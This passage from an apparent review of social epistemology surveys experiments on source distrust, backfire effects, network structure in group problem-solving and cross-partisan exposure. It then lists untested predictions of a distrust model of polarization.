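How much people discount someone who disagrees with them may also depend on who else they can listen to. In *Evidence for Heuristic Evidence Weighting in Real-World Beliefs*, people with strong opinions on a controversial topic read arguments that differed from those opinions by varying amounts. They strongly discounted the other sources when at least one closely agreed with them, but gave the others more weight when even the closest source disagreed somewhat. O'Connor and Weatherall's rule depends only on the distance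 between two people's beliefs, so it may overestimate how stubborn a lone sceptic would be among believers.

### Moving away from the evidence

Some people do treat a distrusted source's claim as evidence for the opposite, much like the agents that anti-update. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 99 people to rate how convincing various claims were, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made them. For example, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended valium for a severe cough. Reliable sources raised the ratings by about 1.8 points and unreliable ones lowered them by about 0.7. In a repeat with 79 people, the rise was 2.2 points and the fall 1.7.

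Collins and colleagues also tested Laputa's assumption that an implausible claim makes people trust its source less. Such a claim lowered ratings of the source's reliability by about 1.1 points in the first experiment. In the repeat, ratings fell by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

These participants had a reason to doubt the sources apart from their beliefs about the claim. The best-known example from a polarised dispute has the same limitation. In 2016 John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky told Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming. Among Australians, supporters of free markets moved further towards accepting human-caused warming than opponents did. But some Americans who strongly supported unregulated markets became less accepting of it. Cook and Lewandowsky attributed this to active distrust of climate scientists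 among a small number of conservatives.

Later research suggests that such "backfire effects" are uncommon. In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported five experiments with more than 10,100 people, in which they corrected false claims on 52 issues. They found no correction that made people believe the false claim more strongly. They did not repeat Cook and Lewandowsky's experiment, so its result may still be genuine, but backfire does not appear to be the usual response to unwelcome evidence.

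Backfire does sometimes occur. In *When the Shot Backfires*, nearly 800 people read an article about violent video games. When the article concluded that the games were harmful, readers with more experience of such games became less inclined to believe that they were. These readers could as easily have been defending a hobby as distrusting the author.

In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) propose a rule under which agreement builds trust and listeners move away from what a distrusted speaker says. They tested the rule on one language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It correctly predicted the direction of 94.7% of 550 changes in opinion and 86.0% of 712 changes in trust. Its predictions also correlated well with the sizes of the changes (.90 and .85), though the researchers had to fit one overall scale for each experiment. These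 results are not evidence about people, and the researchers have not yet tested whether groups of language models split as their simulated agents do.

### Groups searching for a solution

Experiments with groups have mostly tested the effects of network structure rather than distrust. Zollman cites several in which limiting communication sometimes helped a group by encouraging its members to try different things, as in the Zollman effect.

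In 2008 Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone had networked groups guess numbers to earn points. Participants saw their neighbours' guesses and scores as well as their own. Networks built from local cliques did better on problems that required broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that required less. This fits the later finding that sparse networks help mainly with hard problems.

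In a 2016 experiment, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had groups of six combine virtual ingredients to make better remedies. The best remedies required combining discoveries from separate lines of experimentation. Partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones because their members pursued different lines for longer.

Concentrating links on central members can help a group, as can having fewer links. Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019), in *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, assigned 1,620 people to seven kinds of network and found that centralization helped in a task that required people to abandon an inferior solution for a very different one. In Zollman's simulations of six agents, by contrast, how unevenly the links were distributed made no difference.

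Other experiments have people share estimates instead of results. Zollman describes one from 2015 by Martin Jönsson, Ulrike Hahn and Erik Olsson, in which a small-world network (mostly local links with a few shortcuts) produced smaller errors than a complete one. This contradicts simple averaging models, which predict that a complete network should be among the best. But it is not an example of the Zollman effect, because participants had no evidence to gather, so sharing could not have stopped them from gathering it.

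People may also be slow to learn from others even when they don't distrust them. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2025) gave each participant a private clue and paid them for correct guesses. Participants reacted too weakly to what they learned from their neighbours' guesses, even on a complete network. A researcher who saw only that a group was slow to agree could easily mistake this weak reaction for distrust.

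| Experiment | What participants shared | Main difference from the bandit models |
|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues | Guesses and scores | Many options, with similar numbers earning similar scores |
| Derex and Boyd | Attempted remedies and how well they worked | Participants could combine earlier discoveries |
| Jönsson and colleagues | Estimates | Nobody gathered new evidence |
| Agranov and colleagues | Guesses | Each person had one clue and could not gather more |

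The closest laboratory task is a bandit problem that Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) gave to groups. They note that experimental economists had paid little attention to how people produce information that benefits everyone. Their participants' behaviour was consistent with free-riding, in which people leave the costly testing to others. Real groups might therefore collect even less evidence on a doubtful option than the models predict. But the experiment did not examine whether people would distrust colleagues who disagreed with them.

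### Contact across a divide

Field experiments have tested whether hearing more from the other side changes what people believe. In 2023 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 US election. The researchers reduced the content these users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, which increased the content they saw from the other side. This had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, or on other measures such as hostility to the opposing party.

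David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried a stronger intervention in the same year. They paid randomly chosen regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for a month. These viewers learned about things CNN had covered, and some of their attitudes became more moderate.

Neither result shows which mechanism was responsible. The Facebook users might have distrusted the new sources, as O'Connor and Weatherall's agents would. But they might instead have seen few posts that contained evidence about the false claims, or heard enough from like-minded people elsewhere to outweigh the change. The Fox viewers might have learned facts they had never come across, come to trust CNN more, or changed their views because they were hearing less from Fox. Their learning counts against the strongest form of distrust, in which the other side's evidence has no effect.

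Survey experiments face the same problem. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports two, with a total of 6,020 participants. It notes that people may dismiss evidence because they find it untrustworthy or irrelevant to their values, so dismissal alone does not show that they are protecting their party. Dismissal alone also does not show that they distrust the source.

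People can be open to the other side's opinions as well as its evidence. According to *Updating amidst Disagreement*, partisans who know both parties' positions consider the other party's and can become more moderate. But this finding is about policy preferences, and two people can move closer on policy while still disagreeing about the facts.

### Predictions that remain untested

Zollman writes that many of the field's group-level predictions remain untested. The main predictions of the distrust model are among them:

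1. People discount test results more as the source's credence on the disputed question moves away from their own, even when the source's party, expertise and track record stay the same.
2. Beyond some distance, the results have no influence at all.
3. Groups that share every result can split lastingly because of this discounting, and do so less often when one option is clearly better.
4. The same discounting makes beliefs about unrelated questions go together, most strongly when distrust is moderate.

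Testing the first two predictions requires only individual participants. A researcher could put someone in Jill's position when she heard Ian's first report and estimate the distrust multiplier m from the person's new credence. For example, a rise from .3 to .57 would imply an m of 1, and a rise to only .45 would imply an m of 2.

Repeating this experiment with colleagues at many different credences would show whether trust falls steadily as the gap between a colleague's credence and the participant's own grows, and whether it ever reaches zero. Participants would need some reason to doubt the reports, such as knowing that a few colleagues might misreport their results.

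To test the third prediction, researchers could give groups a bandit problem and show everyone all the results. Half the groups would also see the credence of the person who produced each result. The model predicts more lasting splits in those groups. Participants in the other groups could still guess that anyone testing B favours it, but they would not know how strongly.
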